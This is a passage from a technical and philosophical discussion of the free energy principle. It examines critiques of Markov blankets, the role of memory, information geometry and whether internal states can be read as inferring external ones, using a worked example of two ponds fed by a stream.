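A few counterexamples would matter little if sparse coupling usually produced steady-state blankets. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined whether it does in linear systems, where each variable's influence on another is proportional to its own value. They assumed weak coupling and equal noise in all variables, and expanded the precision matrix in powers of the coupling strengths.

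To first order, the entry between internal and external states is zero, so very weakly coupled systems approximately satisfy the blanket condition. To second order, with one variable in each group and noise of strength Γ, the entry is

−(C_ηs C_μs + C_ηa C_μa) / 4Γ,

where C_ηs is the strength of the influence of s on η, and so on. Each product comes from a blanket state that influences both sides, as the stream feeds both ponds. If we weaken the stream's influences from 2 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives −0.005, very close to the exact value. With the original strengths it gives −0.5, whereas the exact value is about −0.22, so the formula is a guide only for weak couplings.

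The second-order term vanishes when the two products happen to cancel, or when no blanket state influences both external and internal states. The latter is true of a one-way loop, in which external states influence sensory states, sensory states influence internal ones, internal states influence active ones, and active states influence external ones. It is also true of a chain in which external states interact only with sensory states, sensory with active, and active with internal. Aguilera and colleagues found that stronger couplings generally destroy the blanket even in these arrangements, unless the couplings are perfectly symmetric.

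Besides perfect symmetry, another exception is the one-way loop in which all four influences have the same strength and the variables have equal noise. Its blanket is exact at every strength for which the loop is stable. This loop is out of equilibrium, because influence always travels round it in the same direction. A driven system can therefore have an exact steady-state blanket, but the blanket will generally stop being exact if one of the four influences becomes slightly stronger than the others.

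Aguilera and colleagues conclude that exact blankets occur only for particular combinations of parameters. They doubt that living things have such combinations, because an organism and its surroundings usually affect each other in different ways and to different degrees. Their models are linear, so it remains open whether exact blankets are more common in nonlinear systems.

Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, took up that question. They first explain why equilibrium is a favourable case. At equilibrium, the probability of a state depends on its energy, and if the variables interact in pairs with no direct interaction between inside and outside, the energy is a sum

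E = E_int(μ, b) + E_ext(b, η).

The probability is then a product of two factors, one that doesn't depend on η and one that doesn't depend on μ, so the blanket is exact. Out of equilibrium, there is no such direct link between how the parts interact and how probable each state is.

They then tested two nonlinear models with six variables each. They measured the departure from a blanket with conditional mutual information, the average information that the internal states provide about the external states when we already know the blanket states. It is zero exactly when the blanket condition holds, and about 0.053 nats for the two ponds.

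The first model was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behaviour. Friston and others had reported a blanket in this pair, but only after replacing its steady state with a Gaussian approximation. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues instead estimated the actual distribution from ten million trajectories and found a clearly nonzero conditional mutual information. The estimate is coarse, since dividing each variable into 25 bins gives about 244 million cells, far more than the number of trajectories. But the same method gave a value near zero when they uncoupled the two systems, so the coarse bins alone do not explain the result.

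The second model was a network of six spins, variables that can only be +1 or −1, for which they could calculate the distribution exactly. The network was at equilibrium and had a perfect blanket when its couplings were identical and symmetric, but it had no perfect blanket when they were random and asymmetric. Across 10,000 random networks for each setting, the departure from a blanket tended to increase with entropy production, which measures how different a system looks forwards and backwards in time.

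This correlation is awkward for a theory of living things, which are far from equilibrium. But the one-way loop shows that distance from equilibrium does not by itself rule out a blanket, and a cell has far more than six variables.

### Why memory conflicts with a steady-state blanket

Memory gives a more general reason to doubt that organisms have steady-state blankets. If μ and η are independent given b, then any information μ carries about η must already be in b. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Biehl and colleagues conclude that, under a steady-state blanket, internal states cannot predict external states better than the blanket states do.

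Memory lets internal states carry information about an external state that the present sensory and active states lack. Suppose you put your keys in a drawer and then sit down in another room. Your brain still carries information about where the keys are, but the present state of your eyes, ears and muscles does not. Your sensory and active states are therefore not a steady-state blanket.

The ponds are a simple example of this. Knowing the stream's present flow lowers the variance of the first pond's level from 3 to 2. Also knowing the second pond's level lowers it to 1.8, because that level still depends on the stream's past flow. In the symmetric chain, knowing b lowers the variance of η from 1.5 to 1, and also knowing μ lowers it no further.

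Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue that there is rarely a reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given the current sensory and active states, and often a reason to expect them to be dependent. Under mild assumptions, however, they are independent given the whole history of sensory and active states. For example, if you remember where you put your keys, that history includes what you saw and did when you put them away, so it can account for what you know about them now.

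### Restricting the solenoidal flow

Friston's group replied to Biehl and colleagues in 2021 by adding a condition on the solenoidal flow, the circulating part of the motion. As Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues describe this version, the solenoidal flow may connect external states with sensory ones, and active states with internal ones, but may not connect external or sensory states with active or internal ones. In a linear system, this restriction and Friston's rule for the flow together guarantee a steady-state blanket.

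Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out the relationship more fully. Write H for the precision matrix and Q for the matrix of solenoidal flow. In a linear system where internal states have no direct influence on external ones, H_ημ is zero exactly when

Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0,

with the sum taken over all the variables other than η. Each term combines circulation between η and some variable i with a statistical link between i and μ. In the pond system, Q_ηb is 1, Q_ημ is 0 and H_bμ is −2/9, so the sum is −2/9 and the blanket fails. Nothing circulates between the two ponds themselves, but circulation between the first pond and the stream is enough.

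The simplest way to meet the condition is to have no solenoidal flow between different variables, but that would put the system at equilibrium. Friston's group proposed a milder restriction, which forbids this flow between active and external states and between sensory and internal states. According to Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, however, the direct influence of an active state on an external one in a weakly coupled system produces solenoidal flow between the two, in proportion to its strength. Forbidding that flow therefore removes most of the system's ability to act on its surroundings, along with most of the influence of sensory states on internal ones.

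Parr and colleagues used a stronger condition, which also excludes solenoidal flow between the blanket and the states on either side. Biehl and colleagues had pointed out that this condition, combined with Friston's rule, leaves a chain in which external states interact only with sensory states, and internal states only with active states. In an animal, light could then change the eye, but the eye could affect the brain only through the muscles. Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names for these states.

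For nonlinear systems, Heins and Da Costa need a further assumption, because the solenoidal flow can vary from place to place. They suggest assuming that the flow connecting two variables depends only on those two. This is plausible for neighbouring cells or particles, but they leave testing whether realistic models satisfy it to future work. They also agree with their critics that sparse coupling does not generally give a Markov blanket.

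### Large systems and weak blankets

Heins and Da Costa also reply that real systems have very many variables. If each variable has solenoidal and statistical links with only a few others, most entries of Q and H are zero. In a large system, two such sparse lists will rarely have nonzero entries in the same places, so the sum above will usually be zero.

This argument has two problems. First, a steady-state blanket is itself a pattern of zeros in H, so assuming that H is sparse comes close to assuming the conclusion. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether the assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like. Second, the argument concerns a typical pair of variables, but a blanket requires every pair to be independent.

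For example, if we take a thousand separate copies of the pond system and count all the first ponds as external, all the streams as the blanket and all the second ponds as internal, there are a million pairs of internal and external variables. Only a thousand pairs, or 0.1 per cent, are dependent given the blanket. But the information that the internal states carry about the external ones, beyond what the streams provide, rises a thousandfold, from 0.053 to about 53 natural units. Adding variables therefore makes a random pair more likely to be independent given the blanket, but doesn't reduce the total dependence across it.

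*Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) relaxes the definition instead. A weak blanket allows limited coupling between inside and outside. *One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) explains the idea with a "blanket index", which measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket and is zero when it has one. The index tends to zero as systems grow. Ramstead takes this as a proof of the "sparse coupling conjecture", Friston and colleagues' proposal that sparse coupling generally produces blankets.

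*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), by Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and several others, concludes from this result that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, because most physical systems are large. It allows that blankets may be rare in small systems like those that Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied.

This reply gives up the strict separation between inside and outside, and the claim that a blanket is either present or absent. Ramstead sees this as an advantage, since a softer boundary may suit things that constantly replace their material, such as the candle flames that Friston had excluded. However, knowing that an index tends to zero as systems grow does not establish how small it is for a particular cell, or how much leakage is too much. A result about a broad class of large systems may also not apply to organisms, whose couplings are far from random. A brain has many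 variables, but it keeps information about the past that its present senses lack, and adding neurons is likely to increase that memory.

If nearly every large system has a blanket, moreover, the problem of the pebble remains.

### From states to histories

The most direct way to handle the problem of memory is to condition on histories. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) states the blanket condition for paths: given the rule for which states may influence which, external and internal paths are independent once we condition on blanket paths. Beck and Ramstead also accept that systems with the right pattern of influences don't generally have a steady-state blanket, and they define an object's boundary by its path.

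This works for both the ponds and the keys, and it does not need a steady state. It also partly answers the enactivists' objection that organisms depend on their history. Sakthivadivel's 2026 paper extends it to imperfect boundaries, using conditional mutual information between whole paths to measure the dependence that the blanket's path leaves unexplained.

A path blanket differs from the boundary Friston first described, though. The state of the membrane or the sense organs at a given moment may not separate the inside from the outside statistically. The boundary's full history does separate them, but no part of the organism needs to contain a record of it. To use that history, an observer must have followed the boundary for long enough that the initial states no longer matter. A few units of time were enough for the ponds, but an animal that remembers its youth would have to be followed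 for most of its life.

The record must also include the boundary states that come after the moment of interest. In a system that acts, later actions carry information about earlier internal states, so the distribution of μ given b's whole path can differ from its distribution given the path so far. An observer predicting the system as it runs has only the path so far.

Defining the blanket over histories also makes it less informative. The path blanket follows from Friston's rule for the flow if the noises are independent and the initial states are known, so finding one adds little to what we already know from the equations of motion. The blanket can still fail if the model omits an influence. For example, if a change in temperature affects both the inside and the outside but not the variables counted as the boundary, the two sides remain dependent even when we know the boundary's whole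 history.

Results derived from the steady-state condition do not automatically hold for a path blanket. This includes the argument that internal states infer external ones, which Biehl et al. and Aguilera, Millidge et al. also dispute on other grounds.

### Causal blankets

In *Causal blankets* (2020), Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed another way of using histories. They begin with only two parts, a system and its environment, and look for the variables through which each affects the other's future. They group all the histories of the environment that lead to the same predictions about the system, given the system's own past. The sensory variable is the label of the group that the environment's history falls into. The active variable is defined in the same way, by grouping the system's histories according to what they predict about the environment.

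In the pond example, suppose the system is the stream and the second pond, and the environment is the first pond. Given the first pond's own past, the stream's present flow is the only part of the system's past that helps to predict the first pond's future, so this flow is the active variable. The first pond's past adds nothing to predictions about the system, so the sensory variable is empty. The method thus captures the one-way influence in this example, which the symmetrical formula for a steady-state blanket cannot express.

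Causal blankets do not require a steady state or dynamics in which the next step depends only on the present. They allow memory because the sensory and active variables can summarise long stretches of the past. This also means the blankets need not correspond to anything with a location, such as a membrane or a set of receptors. To find them, someone must first divide the world into a system and an environment.

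Rosas and colleagues prove that every such division has a causal blanket, whether it separates a cell from its surroundings or cuts the cell in half. The existence of a causal blanket therefore cannot help to choose between proposed boundaries. However, the sensory and active variables account for more of the two parts' joint behaviour in some divisions than in others, and comparing divisions on this measure could help.

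## Information geometry: internal states as beliefs about the outside

In the first of three steps, Parr and colleagues argue that a steady-state blanket makes each internal state a label for a probability distribution over external states. Friston's group call these distributions beliefs. To measure how far apart two beliefs are, they use information geometry, which treats probability distributions as points in a space.

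### The distance between two distributions

The mean and standard deviation specify a Gaussian distribution. If we plot one against the other, each point on the surface is a different Gaussian, and moving across the surface gradually changes the distribution. Such a surface is called a statistical manifold. For a coin toss, the manifold is a line whose only coordinate is the probability p of heads.

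Equal changes in the coordinates can change a distribution by very different amounts. Raising a coin's probability of heads, p, from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes the tosses we see, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the expected number of tails.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes this into account. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, but the discrepancy fades as they get closer. Between p = 0.50 and p = 0.51, the divergence is 0.00020 either way. For a small change dθ in a coordinate θ,

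D ≈ ½ g(θ) dθ².

If we plot the divergence against dθ, we get a curve with its minimum at dθ = 0, where the two distributions are the same. The curvature at that point is the Fisher metric, g (a matrix when there are several coordinates), and the length of the small step is √g times dθ. For the coin, g is 1/[p(1 − p)], so the step from 0.50 to 0.51 has a length of 0.02, and the step from 0.98 to 0.99 has a length of about 0.08.

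For a Gaussian with a fixed variance v, the metric for the mean is 1/v, so the length of a step is the change in the mean divided by the standard deviation. This length determines how much data we need to detect the change. The average of n observations has a standard error of √(v/n), which equals the change in the mean when n is 1 divided by the squared length. Detecting a step of length 0.1 therefore takes about 100 observations.

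The information length of a path is the sum of the lengths of all its small steps. Moving the coin from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a length of 0.64, and moving it back again doubles this, although the coin ends where it began. On a surface, the length also depends on the route. Suppose we move the mean of a Gaussian from 0 to 10, starting and ending with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the mean directly gives a length of 10. Widening the distribution to a standard deviation of 5, moving the mean and then narrowing it again gives only about 6.6, because broad distributions are harder to tell apart. The shortest route, called a geodesic, has a length of about 5.6.

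A path can also be the history of a system. In the earlier example, thousands of copies of a one-variable system started at x = 5 and spread into a cloud around zero. Between times 1 and 2, the cloud travels an information length of about 1.2. After that it travels only about 0.7 more, because it is approaching its steady state. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, use the time at which the length stops growing to measure how long a system's starting point keeps affecting it. They expect this time to be short for a sea slug reflexively withdrawing its gill, and long for a person.

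### The map from inside to outside

Given a blanket state b, some internal states are more likely than others, and so are some external states. Parr and colleagues write μ(b) and η(b) for the most likely of each. In their example, b is the activity of the retina together with the angle of the eyes, η(b) is the most probable location of an object, and μ(b) is the most probable pattern of activity in the visual cortex. They then define a map σ that links the two:

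σ(μ(b)) = η(b).

In the example of the two ponds fed by a stream, we measure all levels relative to their averages and write b for the stream's level. The system is Gaussian, so each pond's most likely level given b is also its mean level given b. We find it by dividing the pond's covariance with b by the variance of b, then multiplying by b. This gives b for the first pond, which is external, and 0.5b for the second, which is internal. The map therefore doubles the internal mean: σ(μ) = 2μ.

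To get from a single external state to a whole distribution, Parr and colleagues use the Laplace assumption, which treats a distribution as Gaussian near its peak. The peak is at σ(μ), and the curvature of the surprisal there gives the variance. The assumption is exact for the ponds, where an expected internal level μ corresponds to a distribution q_μ(η) over external levels with mean 2μ and variance 2. In this sense, internal states encode beliefs about external states.

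The definition assumes that each distribution has only one peak. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) calls this a small assumption, and Parr and colleagues suggest using a further rule to choose between peaks, or using the average instead. But if a sound is equally likely to have come from the left or the right, choosing one peak ignores half the possibilities, and the average puts the source straight ahead, where it almost certainly is not.

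The map also connects averages rather than actual states. If we find the second pond at a level of 1 and know nothing else, our best estimate for the first pond is 0.67, whereas σ gives 2. The estimate is lower because much of the variation in the second pond comes from its own random kicks, which are unrelated to the first pond's level. The difference remains even with an exact blanket. In the symmetric chain from the previous section, σ maps an internal mean of 1 to an external mean of 1, but an actual internal level of 1 predicts an external level of only 0.33.

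Because μ(b) depends only on b, the belief contains only information that is in the present blanket state. In the earlier example of the keys in the drawer, the expected internal state averages over every occasion on which the blanket is in its present state, wherever the keys were. The belief it encodes therefore leaves their location open, even if you remember it. Da Costa and colleagues read σ(μ(b)) as a maximum a posteriori estimate, the most probable external state given the evidence, which here is only the present blanket state. This reading is correct, but only because they define σ to give this result.

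### Two metrics for the same internal states

Internal states now appear in two families of distributions. The first contains distributions over internal states, p_λ(μ), where λ is any parameter that changes the distribution, such as its mean. The second contains the beliefs q_μ(η), parameterized by the expected internal state. Each family has its own Fisher metric, and Parr and colleagues call the pair a dual information geometry. Friston, Wiese and Hobson call the first family's geometry intrinsic and the second's extrinsic.

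For the ponds, we can take λ to be the mean level of the second pond for a given flow of the stream. Suppose that this mean rises by 0.1:

| | Distribution over internal levels | Belief about the external level |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | λ | 2μ |
| Variance | 1.25 | 2 |
| Fisher metric | 1/1.25 = 0.8 | 2²/2 = 2 |
| Length of a shift of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Observations needed to detect it | 125 | 50 |

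The factor of 2² appears because a shift of 0.1 in the internal mean moves the mean of the belief by 0.2. The shift is therefore easier to detect in the distribution of external levels than in the distribution of internal levels.

Friston and colleagues say that each geometry is reducible to the other because the two are necessarily linked. But the link involves more than the internal states. If the random kicks to the first pond became seven times as strong, the variance of its level given the stream would rise from 2 to 8, and the extrinsic metric would fall from 2 to 0.5. The second pond would not change, so the intrinsic metric would still be 0.8. To convert one metric into the other, we need to know σ and how variable the outside is, and we cannot learn either from the internal states alone.

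### When the map exists

The map σ from internal to external states exists if every blanket state has one most likely internal state and one most likely external state, and different blanket states always have different most likely internal states. Parr and colleagues add the second condition. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) says that σ is "assured" by the first alone, but two blanket states could then have the same most likely internal state and different most likely external states, so σ would have to send one internal state to two external states.

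Da Costa and colleagues give the exact condition for Gaussian systems, using averages. The map exists if and only if any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. It is then

σ(μ) = Σ_ηb Σ_μb⁻ μ,

where Σ_ηb and Σ_μb are the covariances of the external and internal states with the blanket, and the raised minus sign means a generalised inverse, which for single nonzero numbers is ordinary division. For the ponds this gives 1/0.5 = 2, as before.

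The condition allows the internal states to lose some information. Da Costa and colleagues note that the visual pathways compress the signal from the retina, so many retinal patterns lead to the same activity in the visual cortex. The map σ still exists if all the patterns that lead to the same activity also go with the same expected scene. But suppose that two streams feed both ponds, and that the expected level of the second pond depends on their total flow, while the expected level of the first depends on only one stream. The same total flow can then go with different expected levels in the first pond, so σ does not exist.

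The formula still returns a value in such cases, but it no longer matches the expected external state. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a million samples from each of two Gaussian distributions, only one of which meets the condition. They sort the samples by blanket state, average the internal and external states in each group, and apply the formula to the internal averages. The results match the external averages only for the distribution that meets the condition.

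They also show that the condition holds with probability 1 if the inside has at least as many variables as the blanket and we draw the precision matrix entries linking the two at random. This suggests that σ will often exist in systems with many internal variables. The result is weaker evidence about organisms, because natural selection and development do not wire them at random, and a nervous system may discard distinctions that matter outside it.

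### Does the blanket create the geometry?

Parr and colleagues conclude that a Markov blanket "induces" the dual geometry. Aguilera and colleagues disagree about σ. They find that, in a linear system, σ depends on whether certain covariance matrices are invertible, a condition separate from both Friston's rule for the flow and the steady-state blanket.

The ponds confirm this, because the map σ and both metrics exist even though the ponds have no steady-state blanket. Neither pond influences the other, and σ exists only because the stream feeds them both.

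σ does not require sparse coupling, a steady-state blanket or a path blanket either. It exists in all three systems compared in the previous section, although each condition fails in at least one of them. σ multiplies the internal mean by 2 for the ponds, by 5/3 when the second pond acts directly on the first, and by 1 for the symmetric chain.

A blanket does not guarantee the map either. Suppose we block the channel from the stream to the second pond. The second pond is now independent of everything else, so all three conditions hold. But its expected level is zero whatever the stream does, while the expected level of the first pond still follows the stream, so no function can map the second pond's expected level to the first's. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* accordingly requires a smooth map as well as a blanket for reading internal states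 as inferences.

An exact steady-state blanket makes p(η | b) equal to p(η | b, μ), so the belief uses all the information about the outside that the blanket and internal states together contain. Friston, Wiese and Hobson rely on this equality when they define the belief. The equality fails for the ponds, because the second pond's actual level carries information about the first that the stream's present flow lacks.

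The map can also run in the opposite direction. Aguilera and colleagues note that it is invertible if a further covariance matrix is invertible, which requires at least as many external variables as blanket variables. For the ponds, the inverse halves the external mean, so the first pond's expected level encodes a belief about the second in the same sense. For an animal, this would mean that its surroundings have beliefs about its brain. The definition of σ alone therefore gives no reason to attribute beliefs only to internal states.

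### Whether these beliefs are representations

The beliefs in this literature are probability distributions. Friston's group say explicitly that they are not beliefs in the ordinary sense, in which a belief can be true or false. Whether internal states represent the outside, as a map represents a city, is a separate question.

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) address this question in *A tale of two densities* by distinguishing two probability distributions. The recognition density, written q above, is the distribution over external states that the internal states encode. The generative model is the joint distribution of external causes and the sensory states they produce. Philosophers such as Gładziejewski had argued that the brain contains the generative model as a structural representation. On this view, a representation resembles its target in structure, and the organism can use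 this resemblance to guide its actions. The organism can also use the representation when its target is absent, and can discover that the representation is wrong.

Ramstead and colleagues reply that this confuses the two distributions. Internal states encode the recognition density, but nothing in the organism encodes the generative model. The organism's behaviour realises the model by keeping the organism in the states typical of its kind, which is what they mean by an enactive reading. The model serves to control action, and it may even describe things the organism has yet to bring about. Their example is a hand movement, which corresponds to nothing in the world until the organism makes it.

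In the pond example, the level of the second pond encodes a distribution over the level of the first, but no feature of the second pond records the joint distribution of the first pond and the stream. That joint distribution, with variances of 3 and 1 and a covariance of 1, describes the whole system over a long time. A brain may be different because its connections change with experience and could carry information about how causes produce sensations. If we count the strengths of these connections as internal states, some internal states may describe part of the generative model. Ramstead and colleagues refer to parameters of the model that are "embodied across spatial and temporal scales", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the model encodes nothing.

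Their argument also allows for representation elsewhere. They accept that internal states have the structural similarity that representationalists look for, provided that the organism creates and maintains it through action. The condition matters because σ alone supplies only the similarity. The second pond's expected level matches the first's, but the pond does not use the match for anything, cannot use it when the stream is dry, and cannot detect an error. To turn the similarity into a representation, we would have to add facts about how a system uses its internal states.

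### From geometry to meaning

In *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) start from the philosopher Frances Egan's deflationary account. On her account, scientists explain a brain mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, and talk of what the mechanism represents in the world is a gloss they add for convenience. Ramstead and colleagues argue that the dual geometry makes this gloss unnecessary because it already connects each expected internal state with a distribution over external states. On their view, the content therefore comes from the system and its surroundings rather than from the scientist.

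They combine this with fictionalism, the view that models can be useful without being literally true, as the ideal gas model is. In their version, the useful fiction is the organism's own, since the external states in its generative model are hypotheses about what causes its sensations and need not correspond to anything real. This is hard to reconcile with the construction of σ, in which η is an actual variable with actual covariances. If the external states are fictions, σ as Parr and colleagues define it cannot give them their content.

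A familiar objection is that correlation is too common to count as meaning. Ramstead and colleagues repeat an example based on William Ramsey's work, in which skin darkens in the sun but we wouldn't say that it represents the sun. They reply that living systems have a semantics built into their dynamics through the extrinsic geometry. But we could construct the same geometry for skin, with the average amount of pigment encoding a distribution over recent sunshine. The reply therefore gives no reason to treat the brain and the skin differently.

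They leave open how such a belief could misrepresent anything. For the expected internal state of a Gaussian system, it cannot, because the belief is by definition the correct distribution given b. A correct distribution can still assign a low probability to the actual external state, so a low probability alone does not make the belief a misrepresentation.

We could instead apply σ to the actual internal state and accept some error, but for the second pond the error would be very large. Its level typically differs from the expected one by about 1.1, so the mean of the belief would typically be off by 2.2, whereas the first pond's level varies by only about 1.4 around its expected value.

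Averaging over many parts helps up to a point. Friston, Wiese and Hobson note that neuroscientists usually take the average activity of a population of neurons to carry a belief, so differences between individual neurons do not matter. If the stream fed a hundred ponds like the second one, each with its own random kicks, the typical deviation of their average level from the expected level would fall from 1.1 to about 0.5. Adding more ponds would lower it little further, because they all share the stream's history. The remaining deviation is memory, and it carries information about the first pond. A definition that counts every departure from the expected internal state as an error would count this memory as an error.

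Ramstead and colleagues suggest that free energy might solve the problem, since it is high when a hypothesis explains the sensory data badly. This would at least provide a standard for error. But free energy can also be high when the hypothesis is correct and the data are unusual, because it is never smaller than the surprisal of the blanket states.

### Markovian monism

Friston, Wiese and Hobson suggest that the intrinsic geometry describes a system as a physical thing, and the extrinsic geometry describes it as something with beliefs. Their position, which they call Markovian monism, holds that there is fundamentally only one type of thing and one type of irreducible property. It also holds that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because of the blanket.

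By "sentience", the authors mean only that a system responds to sensory states, and they say that the mathematics does not settle whether such a system is conscious. They compare it to a lectern, which we could say believes that the best way to persist is to do nothing. That description fits, but it gives us no reason to think that the lectern believes anything.

Friston and colleagues consider several philosophical interpretations and prefer reductive materialism, in which physical properties explain mental ones. Neutral monism holds that the world's basic constituents are neither mental nor physical, and dual-aspect theories hold that reality has both a mental and a physical side. Friston and colleagues object that both views would require every system with a blanket to really represent probability distributions, so that even single-celled organisms would have minds. They accept that dualism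 is consistent with the mathematics but set it aside because, if mental properties are irreducible extras, the blanket does not help to explain them.

The second claim of Markovian monism requires the blanket to be the source of the extrinsic geometry. But the ponds have this geometry even though they lack a steady-state blanket, and the geometry is absent in the blocked pond, which does have one. So even if the extrinsic geometry is relevant to the mind, that doesn't show that the blanket is relevant too.

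Friston and colleagues propose that conscious systems differ from others in having generative models that extend further into the future and compare several courses of action. They also argue that a being puzzled by its own consciousness must have beliefs about its beliefs, which would require blankets nested within blankets. They accept that this makes consciousness a matter of degree, with borderline cases. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* notes that Markovian monism offers no mechanism for consciousness and no account of how a brain would implement one.

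Friston and colleagues also divide systems into those that merely behave as if they computed with beliefs, those we understand better by describing them as computing, and those it is useful to describe as also representing things. The ponds presumably belong in the first group and people in the last. Separating the first two groups would require a theory of what computation is, which Friston and colleagues do not try to provide.

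## Whether internal states behave as if they infer the outside

The map σ matches expected internal states with expected external ones, but it does not describe how either changes. Parr and colleagues address this in the second step of their argument, concluding that the internal and active states of a system at steady state move as if they were lowering variational free energy. The system would then behave as if it were inferring what lies outside its blanket and acting on the result.

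The derivation splits the flow into two parts, restricts one, and uses σ to map the other from the outside to the inside. It also implicitly assumes that the average flow describes how the most likely state moves. Critics have objected to each of these steps.

### Splitting the flow

The flow at steady state, f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ, is the sum of a descending part, −Γ∇ℑ, and a circulating part, Q∇ℑ. In the example of the two ponds fed by a stream, the flow of the first pond is −η + 2b. Its two parts are

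descending: (−5η + 4b + 2μ)/9

circulating: (−4η + 14b − 2μ)/9.

The second pond does not influence the first, yet its level μ appears in both parts and cancels only when we add them. An argument that drops one part can therefore introduce an influence that the system doesn't have.

Biehl and colleagues object that the standard derivation of this formula requires Gaussian noise without memory, and that Friston's papers treat Q and Γ as constant, although both can vary with the system's state when the dynamics are nonlinear. Da Costa and colleagues answer the second objection by proving that, if the equations of motion are smooth enough and the noise has no memory, a distribution is a steady state if and only if the flow splits in this way, with correction terms where Q or Γ varies. The noise requirement still limits the result. Slowly changing weather, for instance, has memory, so a model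 would have to include it among the external states.

### Keeping the circulation within each group

Parr and colleagues next assume, "to keep things simple", that Q is block diagonal. Circulation may then occur among the external states or among the internal states, but not between one group and another. The external flow becomes

f_η = (Q_ηη − Γ_ηη) ∂ℑ/∂η,

so external states respond only to their own surprisal gradient. The ponds violate this assumption, because the circulating part of the first pond's flow comes entirely from the gradient with respect to the stream.

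For weak couplings and equal noise, Aguilera and colleagues find that the circulation between two variables i and j is

Q_ij = ½Γ(C_ij − C_ji),

where C_ij is the strength of the influence of j on i. It vanishes only if the two variables influence each other equally. The stream acts on the first pond with strength 2 and the pond does not act back, so Q is 1 (for the ponds this formula happens to be exact). Biehl and colleagues derive a related result for linear systems of any coupling strength. If all circulation stays within the groups, one group can influence another only if the other influences it in return.

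Together with Friston's rule, this means that active states no longer act on external ones, as described earlier. Only interactions within each group can then keep the system out of equilibrium.

The assumption can fail even when the steady state has a Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues give a system of four variables that obeys Friston's rule and has an exact blanket, but has some circulation between every pair of variables. The sensory state acts on the internal state with a strength of about 0.35. About half of that influence comes from the internal state's own gradient, and the rest comes from circulation between the groups.

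This assumption also conflicts with σ. With the circulation confined, the active flow is (Q_aa − Γ_aa) ∂ℑ/∂a. Friston's rule keeps external states out of this flow, so ∂ℑ/∂a cannot depend on η. Likewise, the gradient of ℑ with respect to internal states cannot depend on external states, and its gradients with respect to sensory and external states cannot depend on internal states. Given the blanket, the most likely external state therefore depends only on the sensory states, and the most likely internal state depends only on the active states.

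If the sensory states vary while the active states stay fixed, the most likely external state changes but the most likely internal state does not, so no function σ can map the internal state to the external one. σ therefore exists only if the most likely external state is the same for every sensory state, in which case there is nothing to infer. The milder restriction that Friston's group proposed in 2021 has the same consequence when Q is constant.

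One way to avoid this problem is to leave the blanket undivided and let it respond to both sides, as in the symmetric chain described earlier. The chain has an exact steady-state blanket, a map σ and no circulation, so we can use it to test the rest of the derivation.

### Moving the gradient inside

By definition, η(b) = σ(μ(b)). If b changes, the chain rule of calculus gives the rate of change of the most likely external state as the slope of σ times the rate of change of the most likely internal state. Parr and colleagues use the same rule to rewrite the surprisal gradient with respect to external states as a gradient with respect to internal ones. With one variable in each group, the result is

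dμ(b)/dt = −Γ_σ ∂ℑ(σ(μ), b)/∂μ,

where Γ_σ is the strength of the external noise divided by the square of the slope of σ. (With several external variables, Q_ηη should also appear here, but Parr and colleagues drop it without explanation.)

They then replace surprisal with free energy. The belief q_μ(η) is a Gaussian whose width does not depend on its mean, so shifting its mean changes the free energy exactly as it changes the surprisal at that mean. For the ponds,

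F = b²/2 + (2μ − b)²/4 + constant.

The first term is the surprisal of the stream's flow, and the second is the divergence between the belief and the correct distribution given b. Free energy is lowest at μ = b/2, the expected level of the second pond. In this form, the equation for μ(b) describes descent on free energy.

Active states need a separate argument. Since external states do not influence active states, Parr and colleagues write the flow of active states as descent on the joint surprisal of internal and blanket states. They then replace μ with σ(μ) to obtain descent on free energy again. In a Gaussian system, this replacement is exact when the internal state is at its expected value, but generally not otherwise. Parr and colleagues compare the result to homeostasis, in which effectors such as muscles and glands correct any departure of sensory states from their normal range.

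The equation for internal states has an odd feature, which is that the external noise sets their speed. Suppose that we slow the outside of the symmetric chain tenfold:

dη/dt = 0.1(−η + 0.5b) + noise,

with the variance of the noise also reduced to a tenth. The steady state does not change, and there is still no circulation. According to the derivation, an expected internal state that we displace from its usual value should now return ten times more slowly. But nothing in the equation for μ has changed, so with b held fixed it returns as fast as before. σ relates the levels of the two sides, and gives no information about how fast either side responds.

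Parr and colleagues include plots in which displaced internal states return to their most likely value and the free energy falls. They computed these plots from the equations above, so the plots illustrate the derivation but do not test it.

### Average flow and the flow of the average

Aguilera and colleagues object most strongly to the treatment of averages. The derivation uses one symbol for the average external flow given b and for the rate of change of the most likely external state, and sets both equal to an expression proportional to the surprisal gradient at that state. We can compute all three at b = 1:

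| At b = 1 | Ponds | Symmetric chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average external flow | +1 | 0 |
| Average rate of change of the most likely external state | −1 | −0.25 |
| Surprisal gradient at that state | 0 | 0 |

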